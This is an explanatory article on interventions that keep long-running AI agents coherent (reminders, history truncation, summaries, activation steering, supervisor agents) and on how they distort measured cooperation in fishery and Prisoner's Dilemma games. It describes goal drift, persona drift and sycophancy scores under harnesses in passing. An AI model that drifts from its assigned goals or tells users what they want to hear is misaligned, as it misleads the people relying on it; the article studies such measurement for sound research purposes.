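# Stabilizing interventions for long-running AI agents and their effect on measured cooperation

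## Why long agent runs are stabilized, and the five ways of doing it

A stabilizing intervention is anything added to a long run of an AI agent to keep the agent coherent, in role or on goal. Some interventions change the text the agent reads, by repeating its instructions, deleting old parts of its history or replacing them with a summary. Others change the model's internal computation or use another model to monitor the agent. Researchers also use long runs to measure whether agents cooperate with one another, and an intervention that stabilizes an agent may also change how often it cooperates.

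### What an agent reads, and how it drifts

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model (a program that reads text and produces more text) that uses tools on its own in a loop. At each step the model reads a text and chooses an action, such as a web search, a message or a move in a game. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next step.

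That text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions on the agent's purpose and the rules that apply. The system prompt may also assign a character. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of agents for 15 days and used the system prompt to assign roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. The history of earlier actions and results follows, often with the model's own reasoning, and the newest observation comes last. The model carries nothing over between steps, so an agent cannot take into account anything the text leaves out.

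A model's context window limits how much text it can read when it produces its next output. The window is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. According to *MEMENTO* (2026), most agents append every thought, action and observation to their context, so the history grows while the window stays the same size. In a demonstration in *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a research agent had to read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, some 329,000 tokens in total, before it wrote its report. Larger windows only postpone the problem, because models make poorer use of long texts well before they reach the limit. Anthropic calls this "context rot" and says that a model recalls what is in its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

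Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behavior during a run, with no change to the model or its assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses "goal drift" for behavior that diverges from what the system prompt specifies. An agent can also lose its assigned character, and *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes the answers at the end of such a session as "correct in content, hollow in voice". Akkil and colleagues argue that short tests tend to miss drift because small biases may need days or weeks to compound. Not every change in behavior is drift. An agent that starts to overfish after its neighbor has emptied half the lake may be sensibly pursuing its original goal, and a log of its catches will not always show whether it has drifted.

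### A shared lake at round 150

As an example, two agents, A and B, fish the same lake for 200 rounds. The rules follow a fishery that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) designed for simulations of up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. In each round, both agents privately choose a catch, the harness then reveals both catches, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

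From a full lake, A and B can take 25 tons each forever, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If B takes 35 tons instead, only 40 remain and the lake recovers only to 80. Suppose B did this once, in round 60, that both agents then held back to 15 tons in round 61, and that they have taken 25 tons each ever since. In an unassisted run, one without any of the five interventions, agent A would read something like this at round 150:

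> You are Fisher A. You share a lake with Fisher B. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each round the remaining fish double, up to that limit. Below 5 tons they die out. Your goal is the largest total catch over the long run.
>
> Round 1: you 25, B 25, lake now 100.
>
> *(rounds 2 to 59, the same)*
>
> Round 60: you 25, B 35, lake now 80.
>
> Round 61: you 15, B 15, lake now 100.
>
> *(rounds 62 to 149: you 25, B 25, lake now 100)*
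>
> This is round 150. How many tons do you catch?

The run is a hypothetical illustration. Bare lines like these would easily fit in a modern context window. But Piatti and colleagues also let their agents talk after each harvest. If talk and reasoning added 1,000 tokens per round, A's history would reach 149,000 tokens by round 150.

### The five interventions

In instruction re-injection, the harness repeats the goals, rules or role description in the context during the run, either every set number of steps or when some condition triggers it. It deletes nothing. The method is meant to counter the growing amount of text between the system prompt and the agent's next decision. In a similar method, the agent writes the reminders itself. Anthropic describes agents that keep notes in a file outside the context window and reread them after a reset, so that a goal noted in the first hour is in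 the context again in the third. In the fishery, A would read all 149 lines of history and then, just before the question, a line such as "Remember: your goal is the largest total catch over the long run." The harness could instead repeat the warning that the fish die out below 5 tons, which would be just as faithful to the system prompt but would emphasize restraint.

Context truncation deletes older history, so the agent sees only recent events. In the form that *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes, a program checks after every turn whether the text exceeds a limit, and if so it drops the oldest turns. This keeps the run inside the context window and removes text that the model would use badly, but the agent loses everything in the dropped turns, relevant or not. Some variants delete more selectively. One in *The Complexity Trap* (2025) keeps the agent's reasoning and actions and replaces only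 old observations, such as file contents, with a short placeholder. Anthropic's programming interface has a similar setting, which by default starts clearing old tool results at 100,000 tokens and keeps the latest three.

In repeated games the cut is usually a history length, the number of past rounds that an agent can see. With a history length of 10, A at round 150 reads the system prompt and rounds 140 to 149, in which both agents caught 25 tons every time. A can no longer see that B overfished in round 60, so B looks like a partner that has never done so.

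A forced summary replaces detailed history with a shorter text, written by the agent's own model, a separate model, or a simple program that fills in totals. It is "forced" because the harness sets the timing. According to He, Anthropic's interface summarizes at 150,000 tokens by default, which A's talkative version of the fishery would reach a round or two later. Many systems keep recent turns word for word and summarize only what came before. Like truncation, summarizing frees space, but it is also meant to keep the gist of what it removes. A summary may still omit what a later task needs, as *MarkovSim* (2026) notes, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated summarizing can gradually distort facts.

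The summary of rounds 1 to 139 that agent A receives might read "Both fishers almost always took 25 tons. The lake is full." or "B has overfished before. The lake is full." Both are accurate, and the last ten rounds follow word for word in either case. But the two summaries give A different impressions of B, and A can no longer look up the original lines.

Activation steering toward a persona changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer computes for every token, while the model generates its answer. It doesn't edit the text the model reads. It requires access to the model's internals, so in practice the developer does it, or a researcher with an openly released model. It is meant to keep the model from losing its character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) observed that models drifted from their usual helpful persona in therapy-like conversations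 and philosophical discussions about AI, while requests for help with code or writing mostly kept them in it.

To find a direction to steer in, Lu and colleagues had three open models answer 240 questions both as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default persona. Steering adds a multiple of the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, at every token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) summarizes their gentler version, activation capping, as setting a lower bound, raising values that fall below it and leaving the rest unchanged.

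With steering or capping, A reads exactly the unassisted text above at round 150, and only the model's computation differs. This axis points toward a helpful assistant, not toward a fisher who wants the largest catch, so pushing the model toward the assistant could make it play the fisher less consistently.

A supervisor agent is a separate model that watches other agents and corrects, redirects or resets them. *AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sahni and colleagues, 2025) adds one to simulations of social life because they often stall. Only 6 of 28 runs without it finished successfully. In some, a professor never announced the homework and the students waited indefinitely. In a party-planning scenario, the agents noticed a bird and talked about it for the rest of the run. Every 60 seconds, the supervisor checks the simulation's logs against milestones and failure conditions set by the user. If something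 has gone wrong, it moves an agent to another place or prompts one to speak. It writes this event into the simulation's database, so the other agents perceive it as an ordinary event and choose their own response.

A supervisor in the fishery might have stepped in after round 60 and prompted B to apologize. At round 150, A's history would then contain one extra line: "B: I took too much. I will go back to 25." A could not tell from the text that the supervisor had prompted the apology.

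### How researchers measure cooperation

The fishery is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. The standard miniature version is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and the two choices together fix the points for both. With illustrative payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
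|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A earns one point more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B. If both defect, each gets 1 point, though each would have had 2 if both had cooperated.

Two other games recur in this research, and *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of both. In its public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one point. The game multiplies the contributed points by 1.5 and divides them equally among all three players. Each contributed point returns only half a point to its giver, so a player always earns more by keeping it, but each player earns 1.5 points if all three contribute and only 1 if all three keep their points.

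In the classic trust game, one player sends money, which grows before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. In Liu and colleagues' version, both players move at once. Each earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator can earn 20.

The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which an agent takes the cooperative action. These are easy to count in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the fishery someone first has to define cooperation. One reasonable rule is that an agent cooperates if it takes no more than half of what the lake can replace, which means 25 tons from a full lake and 20 from a lake of 80. The two agents made 298 decisions up to round 149, and by this rule only B's catch in round 60 was a defection, so the cooperation rate is 297 out of 298, or 99.7 percent. Piatti and colleagues use other measures,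 including how many months the stock survives and what share of catches exceeds the sustainable limit. The cooperation rate also does not show the order of decisions. Two agents that cooperate for a hundred rounds and then defect for a hundred have a rate of 50 percent, and so can two that switch back and forth throughout.

Repetition changes what a self-interested player should do. Liu and colleagues told their agents that after each round there was a 99 percent chance of another, so a game lasts 100 rounds on average. Suppose that both players of the game in the table cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Steady cooperation earns a player 2 points a round, or an expected 200 in total. A player who defects now gets 3 points, then 1 point in each of an expected 99 further rounds, for a total of 102.

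The 98-point difference comes entirely from the other player's response, and a player can respond only to behavior it can see. At a history length of zero, nobody can retaliate or forgive, so defecting earns one more point every time. Longer histories do not reliably increase cooperation, which fell as agents saw more of the past in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game that Liu and colleagues tested.

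In their experiments, the prompt gives each agent the rules, the long-run goal and a list of recent rounds, and the researchers choose how long that list is. The fishery harness similarly determines what history each agent sees at round 150. With the same model and the same lake, agent A may keep taking 25 tons because it sees ten calm rounds, or may take 30 as a precaution because it reads in a summary that B has overfished before. If an intervention changes what an agent sees or how its model computes, it is unclear how much of the measured cooperation comes from the agent and how much from the intervention.

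## What a cooperation score measures when the agent has been stabilized

Suppose a model cooperates in 85 percent of its decisions while the harness repeats its instructions every ten rounds. To separate the reminder's share from the model's, write Y(m, z) for the cooperation rate of model m under the interventions z, in a fixed game with fixed partners. Y(m, none) is the rate in the unassisted run. The intervention effect is then

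Y(m, z) − Y(m, none)

Both terms are averages over many runs, because a model's choices are partly random and a single run can fall well above or below the average.

### One harness for two models

A natural way to compare two models is to run both in the same harness. With intervention z, the measured gap between model A and model B is

Y(A, z) − Y(B, z) = [Y(A, none) − Y(B, none)] + [effect on A − effect on B]

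The first bracket is the gap between the unassisted models. The second is the bias from using the stabilized gap to estimate the unassisted one. It is zero only if z moves both rates by the same number of points. Giving both models the same reminder does not guarantee that, because the same text can affect them differently.

In an invented example, a reminder adds 5 points to model A and 45 to model B:

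| | Unassisted | With reminder | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Model B | 40% | 85% | +45 |

Without the reminder, A leads by 20 points, and with it, B leads by 20. The order reverses because the bias, 5 − 45 = −40 points, is twice the original gap and in the opposite direction. A reader who saw only the scores with the reminder would conclude that B is the more cooperative model, which is true only when both models have the reminder.

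A reminder is also unlikely to raise every model's cooperation rate equally, because no rate can exceed 100 percent. A model at 95 percent can gain at most 5 points, while a model at 40 percent can gain 60. A strong enough reminder could bring both to 100, and they would then have the same score even though they behave very differently without the reminder.

Harnesses affect models unequally, at least on measures other than cooperation. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, by direct question and inside three kinds of harness. One kind, called map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 on the same questions. Map-reduce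 lowered scores by an average of 7.3 points across all models and benchmarks, a figure that does not show these opposite changes. The two other kinds of harness changed the average by less than one point, so a harness does not always have a large overall effect. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, and therefore asks for a replication by an independent team that builds with a different model.

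Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, found a similar split in 180 transcripts from three models. They scored how well an answer helps the user check it. A prompt that explicitly asked for such help lifted one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. Both studies give a reason to expect unequal effects in social dilemmas, but neither measured cooperation, so they can't be used to estimate how large those effects are.

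### Garbled rounds

The formula subtracts Y(m, none), the unassisted rate, which may not be well defined for a long run. In another invented run of 100 rounds, the agent's output is garbled in 50 because it names no move, names two, or breaks off halfway. The agent cooperates in 40 of the 50 valid rounds.

| Treatment of the 50 garbled rounds | Calculation | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40 / 50 | 80% |
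| Count them as defection | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Assume all would have been cooperative | 90 / 100 | 90% |

All three figures come from the same log. If nobody knows what the agent would have done in the garbled rounds, we can conclude only that its cooperation rate lies between 40 and 90 percent. Suppose that a reminder eliminates the garbling and the agent then cooperates in 70 of 100 rounds. Whether the reminder appears to have made the agent more or less cooperative depends on how the researcher scores the garbled rounds. The measured effect is −10 points if the researcher drops them, +30 if they count as defection, and −20 if they all count as cooperation.

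Dropping the garbled rounds is neutral only if they resemble the valid ones. An agent might garble its output mainly when the history gets complicated, for example after its neighbor has overfished. Those are the rounds in which it would be most likely to retaliate, so dropping them would make it look more forgiving than it is. Clinical trials have a similar problem. According to the International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline agreed by drug regulators and companies, dropping some of a patient's measurements can, like dropping the patient, leave the randomized groups no longer comparable.

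If Fisher A's reply is illegible, a researcher can exclude that round from the score, but the harness still has to enter a catch for Fisher A, and Fisher B will see that catch and respond to it. If the harness enters zero tons, the round counts as cooperative under the fair-share rule, because zero is below any sustainable limit. An agent that garbled half its replies would then score 90 percent, and the lake would stay full partly because the agent was incoherent. Repeating the agent's last catch instead would change both the lake and Fisher B's behavior.

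In Gringras's study, detecting refusals by keyword search instead of using a model as judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. Gringras also recomputed the main result under 18 combinations of analytic choices, including how to treat answers that the software could not read. A cooperation study could likewise recompute its results under different treatments of garbled rounds, and report how many rounds were garbled.

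Even without garbling, a long unassisted run can exceed its context window. In the talkative version of the fishery, a window of 100,000 tokens is full by about round 100. After that, the harness must delete or summarize earlier text, or end the run. Y(m, none) would therefore not exist for a run of 200 rounds, and researchers could only compare one intervention with another.

### The unassisted run as the only evidence

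One position is that only the unassisted run reveals a model's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way under stated conditions, and that every other run measures the reminder or the supervisor. Philosophers have studied a similar problem with ordinary objects. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do something in a condition if and only if it would do it if the condition occurred. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break when struck.

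Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) gives two counterexamples. A fragile glass cup does not break when struck because packing inside it keeps it from deforming. The cup is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility. A gold chalice is not fragile, but an angel has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it, so it would break and mimic fragility. In both cases, something other than the object itself causes the misleading behavior.

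On this view, model B's 85 percent cooperation rate is a mimic, because the reminder causes the cooperation from outside, as the angel causes the breaking. B's true rate would be the 40 percent it shows without the reminder.

But the same concepts can support the opposite conclusion. A long history may have buried the goal that B would otherwise pursue. In that case the history is the mask, and a reminder that repeats the system prompt removes it. The content of the reminder gives some evidence about which account is right. "Remember: your goal is the largest total catch over the long run" repeats what a fisher already knew, while "A good fisher always leaves half the lake" adds a new rule. Cooperation that appears only after such a rule is added is more plausibly a mimic.

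Activation steering resembles a third device from this literature, the "electro-fink". The encyclopedia describes it as a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live at that moment. The electro-fink changes the wire, whereas packing prevents a glass from breaking without changing the glass. Activation capping works much like the electro-fink, since it too acts only when triggered. It changes the model's computation but not its stored weights, the numbers fixed by training, so whether it changes the model depends on what "the model" means.

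So masks and mimics alone do not favor the unassisted run. Someone first has to decide which conditions are normal for the model, and there is no special reason to treat a run with a growing history and a default for illegible replies as normal. The unassisted rate is still the right measure for a researcher who wants to know how a model will behave in a harness without reminders.

### The deployed system as the right object

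Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that claims about deployed behavior need evidence from the deployed system. They write behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and C the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. In their example, two medical services use the same model. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one service passes the question straight to the model, which answers at once. The other makes the model ask about medical history, medications and allergies before it answers. Testing the weights alone cannot distinguish the two services. Akkil and colleagues likewise treat the whole system as the unit of analysis in their simulated towns.

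If a system cooperates 85 percent of the time, the model might cooperate 40 percent of the time on its own, with the intervention adding 45 points, or 80 percent, with the intervention adding 5. The system score alone does not distinguish these cases. The difference matters a great deal once an operator changes the reminder or another team puts the same model into a different harness, but hardly at all to an operator who will run exactly this system.

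Clinical trial planners face the same choice over rescue medication, the additional drug a patient receives when the assigned treatment does not work well enough. ICH asks them to specify an estimand, a precise description of the effect the trial is meant to estimate, before choosing a statistical method. It classes rescue medication as an intercurrent event, which is an event after treatment begins that affects whether a measurement exists or how to interpret it.

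The diabetes drug dapagliflozin, which went before a public advisory committee in 2011, is a practical case. As Fletcher (2015) describes it, the main outcome was the change over 24 weeks in HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels. The analysis treated all data after the start of rescue medication as missing, because it was meant to estimate the effect of the initially assigned treatment. Bretz (2025) quotes a reviewer who added an analysis that used patients' outcomes whether or not they had received rescue medication. The first analysis was meant to estimate the drug's effect without rescue medication, and the second what happens to patients who start on the drug and get extra help if they need it. More data from the same trial would not settle which to prefer, because they estimate different effects.

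The FDA, the US drug regulator, has published the ICH text as nonbinding guidance, including its five strategies for handling intercurrent events. The treatment policy strategy uses every outcome regardless of the event. For agents, this means scoring the deployed system and counting reminders and resets as part of what the researcher is testing. The hypothetical strategy estimates what the outcome would have been if the event had not occurred, which for agents would be the outcome of an unassisted run.

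The FDA's text includes a caution about the hypothetical strategy that applies closely to agents. The phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. "How would the model cooperate without the supervisor?" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the supervisor is switched off and the agent is left to drift, or that the agent never drifts and so never needs correcting. An unassisted run measures cooperation in the first case, but it gives little evidence about how a model that stayed coherent would behave.

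A reminder given every ten rounds from the start is part of the assigned treatment, because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. A supervisor that steps in only when an agent drifts is closer to rescue medication, and it steps in more often for models that drift more. With the same supervisor, one model can receive two corrections and another forty. Studies that use a supervisor should report the number of corrections for each model, since the cooperation score doesn't show it.

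### The disposition as a whole profile

Choi and Gundersen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, answer the problem of masks differently, by specifying in the condition whether the glass is packed. A packed glass can then be disposed to break when struck without packing but not when struck with it. In the same way, model B is disposed to cooperate 40 percent of the time without a reminder and 85 percent of the time with one, and neither figure is a correction of the other.

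A disposition can also be understood as the whole profile of behavior across conditions. Many philosophers accept "multi-track" dispositions, which have more than one pair of trigger and response. The standard example is an electron's charge, since the force on the electron varies with its distance from another charge. By analogy, model B's strong response to reminders is a fact about B, and model A's lack of response is a fact about A. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing single scores with alignment profiles, and Gringras's figures also support this. The estimated reliability of one combined safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.251, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to support a decision about deployment.

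A profile does not show which model is more cooperative. Manley and Wasserman, also in the encyclopedia, propose that a thing is disposed to act in some way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of cases. One thing can then be more disposed than another, and the proposal also works for masks, because a fragile glass still breaks in most cases in which someone strikes it. But it is difficult to decide how to count and weight the cases. In the invented example, equal weight on the two conditions gives both models an average of 62.5 percent. Model B scores higher if reminded runs get slightly more weight, and model A scores higher if unassisted runs do.

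A profile also needs a limited set of conditions. A system prompt that orders the agent to cooperate in every round might bring most models close to 100 percent, and a researcher who included enough such conditions could make any model look cooperative. Limiting the conditions also keeps the testing manageable, since five on-or-off interventions give 32 combinations for every model and game, even without varying the strength of a reminder or the length of a history.

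### Degraded runs as no evidence at all

One could object that an agent that garbles half its replies is no longer playing the game, so its log can't show whether the model would cooperate. ICH makes a similar point about trials, where no measurements exist after a participant dies. The objection is reasonable for illegible replies, and it is a reason not to count them as defection, since an agent that fails to name a catch hasn't chosen to overfish.

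Three more strategies from the ICH text offer alternatives to discarding such runs:

- A composite variable strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A patient who stops treatment because of toxicity counts as a treatment failure. If the outcome of interest is that an agent reliably makes cooperative moves, the garbled run scores 40 percent, and the figure describes reliability and willingness together.
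- A while-on-treatment strategy uses only the data before the event. A researcher would score each agent up to its first garbled reply or its first reset. The FDA's text advises particular care if the event occurs differently in the groups under comparison. A model that lasts 30 rounds and a model that lasts 150 would be scored on different stretches of the game.
- A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to subjects in whom the event would not occur. For agents, these are the runs that would stay coherent both with the reminder and without it.

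The principal stratum is easy to confuse with the runs that stayed coherent. Suppose unassisted agents stay coherent only in easy games, where the neighbor never overfishes, and a reminder keeps agents coherent in difficult games as well. A researcher who kept only the coherent runs from each group would compare unassisted agents in easy games with reminded agents in both easy and difficult games. The reminder might then appear to reduce cooperation even if it changed no decisions.

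Researchers can observe the same agent run with and without the reminder, which doctors cannot do with a patient and rescue medication. The harness can save the complete text at round 60 and continue from it many times with the reminder and many times without. This shows how often the agent produces garbled output and how often it overfishes under each condition.

The objection is much weaker for moves that are easy to interpret. But an agent that takes 35 tons at round 120 may have lost track of its goal, or it may have concluded that the other fisher is about to defect. A researcher who discards all such runs as degraded also discards any deliberate defection, so the remaining runs will look cooperative whatever the model is like. The researcher could check for confusion by asking a copy of the agent, at the moment it overfishes, to state the rules, the stock and its goal. If it gets them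 right, confusion is a poor explanation for the catch.

Neither the unassisted run nor the rule against degraded runs works as a general standard, though each is useful for a narrower question. For a decision about a deployed system, that system is the right one to test. A profile keeps the most information if it separately reports the unassisted cooperation rate, the rate in the harness people will use, and the share of garbled rounds. Anyone who ranks agents using the profile has to specify the conditions the ranking applies to.

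### A circular measure of stability

An intervention can also contaminate the measurement if the score rewards what the intervention supplies. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports on 847 simulated workflows in which teams of agents handle tasks such as database reports, equity research and compliance checks. Rath modeled the agents on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than running real agents for months, and set the standard of correctness through the simulation's parameters.

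Rath detects drift by comparing later behavior in each workflow with the first 20 interactions. An Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures into one number, where 1 means perfect stability. The weights are 0.30 for response consistency, 0.25 for tool use, 0.25 for coordination between agents, and 0.20 for a group that includes output length and human corrections. Rath counts an agent system as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

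Rath then tested three fixes over 200 interactions, with 50 simulated workflows for each and 50 controls. The best single fix was "adaptive behavioral anchoring", a form of instruction re-injection. It adds examples from the baseline period to the prompt, and more of them as measured drift grows.

| Condition | Index at start | Index after 200 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.94 | 0.67 |
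| Periodic summaries of the history | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Routing work to stable agents and resetting drifting ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Anchoring shows the agent its early behavior, and the index gives higher scores to later behavior that resembles it. An agent that copied its first 20 interactions, mistakes included, could score well on much of the index. Some parts, such as how often humans have to step in, don't directly depend on imitation, but the index combines them with parts that do into a single number. Rath's comparison of the fixes gives index values but not the share of tasks agents completed with each fix, so it can't show whether anchoring made them better at their work.

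Another problem is that the simulation's results follow from assumptions Rath built into it, including how fast agents drift and how they respond to examples, so they cannot show that real agents drift at this rate or that anchoring would hold them steady. In the limitations section, Rath nonetheless describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, with observation windows of up to 18 months, which could mislead a reader who skipped the methods.

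Rath did not measure cooperation, but the same circularity could easily arise in a cooperation study. If Fisher A takes 25 tons in each of its first 20 rounds and the harness keeps showing it those rounds, it will probably continue, and its stability, measured as similarity to the opening rounds, will be high. If A takes 35 tons at the start, anchoring would preserve the overfishing and the stability score would be just as high. A sound test of a stabilizing intervention needs an outcome that the inserted text does not define, such as the stock of fish at the end.

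### Designs that estimate an intervention effect

In the basic design, each model plays the same game against the same kind of partner with the intervention on and off, and researchers randomly assign runs to the two conditions. The unit of analysis is the run, because the 200 rounds of one game depend on one another. Testing whether the intervention biases a comparison between two models requires all four cells of the table above, which cover A and B, each with and without the reminder.

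If the average in each cell has a standard error of s, the effect of stabilization on one model has a standard error of about 1.4s, and the difference between the effects on two models has a standard error of 2s. Estimating that difference as precisely as a single cooperation rate takes four times as many runs in each cell. A study can therefore have enough runs to rank models in one harness but too few to determine whether the harness produced the ranking.

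Testing a reminder at several doses is more informative than testing it only on and off. For example, the harness might repeat the instruction every 50, 20, 10 or 5 rounds. If cooperation rises steadily with the dose, the reminder is a more plausible cause than an accident of a single setting. Two models may also respond at different doses, so a comparison at one dose could measure one model at its peak and the other before it has begun to respond. Gringras used a similar design to study safety, with four intensity levels for the harness's interventions, six models and 600 questions, for 14,400 evaluations in all.

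Many long runs use a bundle of interventions, such as reminders, summaries and a supervisor. Testing the whole bundle measures its combined effect, as Gringras notes of harnesses that contain their own internal prompts. To find what one part contributes, researchers remove it and keep the rest, but the result can differ from that part's effect on its own. In a hypothetical case, a model cooperates 40 percent of the time unassisted, 60 percent with reminders, 55 percent with summaries and 62 percent with both. Reminders add 20 points on their own but only 7 when summaries are already in place, perhaps because a good summary also restates the goal. Both numbers are correct, so researchers should state which one they are reporting.

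A placebo text separates the effect of a reminder's content from the effect of inserting any text. Like a reminder, it lengthens the history and puts new words just before the decision. It matches the reminder in length, position and timing but does not mention goals or restraint. In the fishery, it might describe the color of the boats. Comparing placebo runs with unassisted runs measures the effect of the interruption, and comparing reminder runs with placebo runs measures the effect of the reminder's content. Choosing a neutral text takes care, since a line about the beauty of the lake could encourage restraint. Liu and colleagues' memory-sanitization experiment applies similar logic to the history that agents see.

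In a withdrawal design, the harness applies the intervention for the first part of the run and then stops. If reminders end at round 100 and Fisher A starts to overfish by round 110, its cooperation probably depended on them. If A goes on taking 25 tons, the reminders may have had no effect in the first place, which a comparison with unassisted runs can check. They may also have produced 100 calm rounds that now sustain A's cooperation because they are in its history. To test this, the researcher can copy the run at round 100 and continue it once with the full history and once with the history cut to a few rounds. If A keeps cooperating only with the full history, the history was sustaining its cooperation.

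## Experiments that shorten, edit or summarize the agents' history

Researchers have measured the effect of history length on cooperation more directly than the effect of any other intervention, because the harness of a repeated game must set a history length and can easily vary it. Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and found that cooperation fell as histories grew longer, which they called the "memory curse". They then changed who could see the history, what it contained and whether the agents reasoned in writing. There is much less evidence on forced summaries, and most of it concerns lost instructions rather than lost cooperation.

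### Nine history lengths

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, ranging from 7 billion weights (Mistral-7B) to about 120 billion (GPT-OSS-120B). In each run, two or three copies of one model played each other. Before each move, every copy received short lines listing the players' choices and points from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The moves had neutral labels such as A0 and A1, and the prompt asked for at most 500 words of reasoning before the choice. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

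Three of the four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game. In the fourth, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Against a claim of 5, a claim of 4 earns 6 points, and undercutting by one point remains the best reply at each lower claim until both players claim 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation, so two agents that always claim 4 have a cooperation rate of zero, although they earn four-fifths of what they would earn by both claiming 5.

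Liu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many rounds the agents played. In the methods section, each game has a 99 percent chance of continuing after every round, up to a maximum of 500. Such games last about 100 rounds on average, and fewer than one in a hundred reaches round 500. In the appendix, however, they describe runs of 500 rounds each and quote an agent's reasoning from round 500. The number of reasoning texts they report, 378,000, also fits only the longer runs. Seven models, four games, nine history lengths and three repeats make 756 runs, and 756 runs of 500 rounds give 378,000 texts if each round counts as one, although each player wrote one. If the games had ended at random, the 756 runs would have lasted about 75,000 rounds in all, and the players would have written fewer than 170,000 texts.

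So the harness almost certainly played all 500 rounds, and the 99 percent chance appeared only in the agents' prompt. The run length matters most for long histories, because an agent with a history length of 80 has a full record only from round 81. That leaves 420 rounds with a full record in a 500-round run but would leave only 20 in a 100-round run.

Cooperation declined in 18 pairings of model and game. Liu and colleagues class ten others as immune, with cooperation at 95 percent or more across all history lengths. In their appendix, only nine of the ten meet that standard, and only from a length of 2 upward. One of the nine, Gemma-3-12B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated 2.7 percent of the time with no history. The tenth pairing, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, was below 95 percent at lengths 3, 5 and 10, with a low of 90.2 percent at 10. The 18 declines differ greatly in size.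 Between lengths 2 and 80, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell 85 points in the trust game and Mistral-7B's fell 3.

These are the cooperation rates, in percent, for six of the pairings:

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
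| Mistral-7B, public goods | 65.6 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 71.0 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 95.9 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B had a cooperation rate of 92.1 percent with a history length of 2 rounds and 20.6 percent with a length of 80. The weights, rules and stated goal were the same. A researcher who chose the two-round window only to save tokens would have reported that the model is cooperative.

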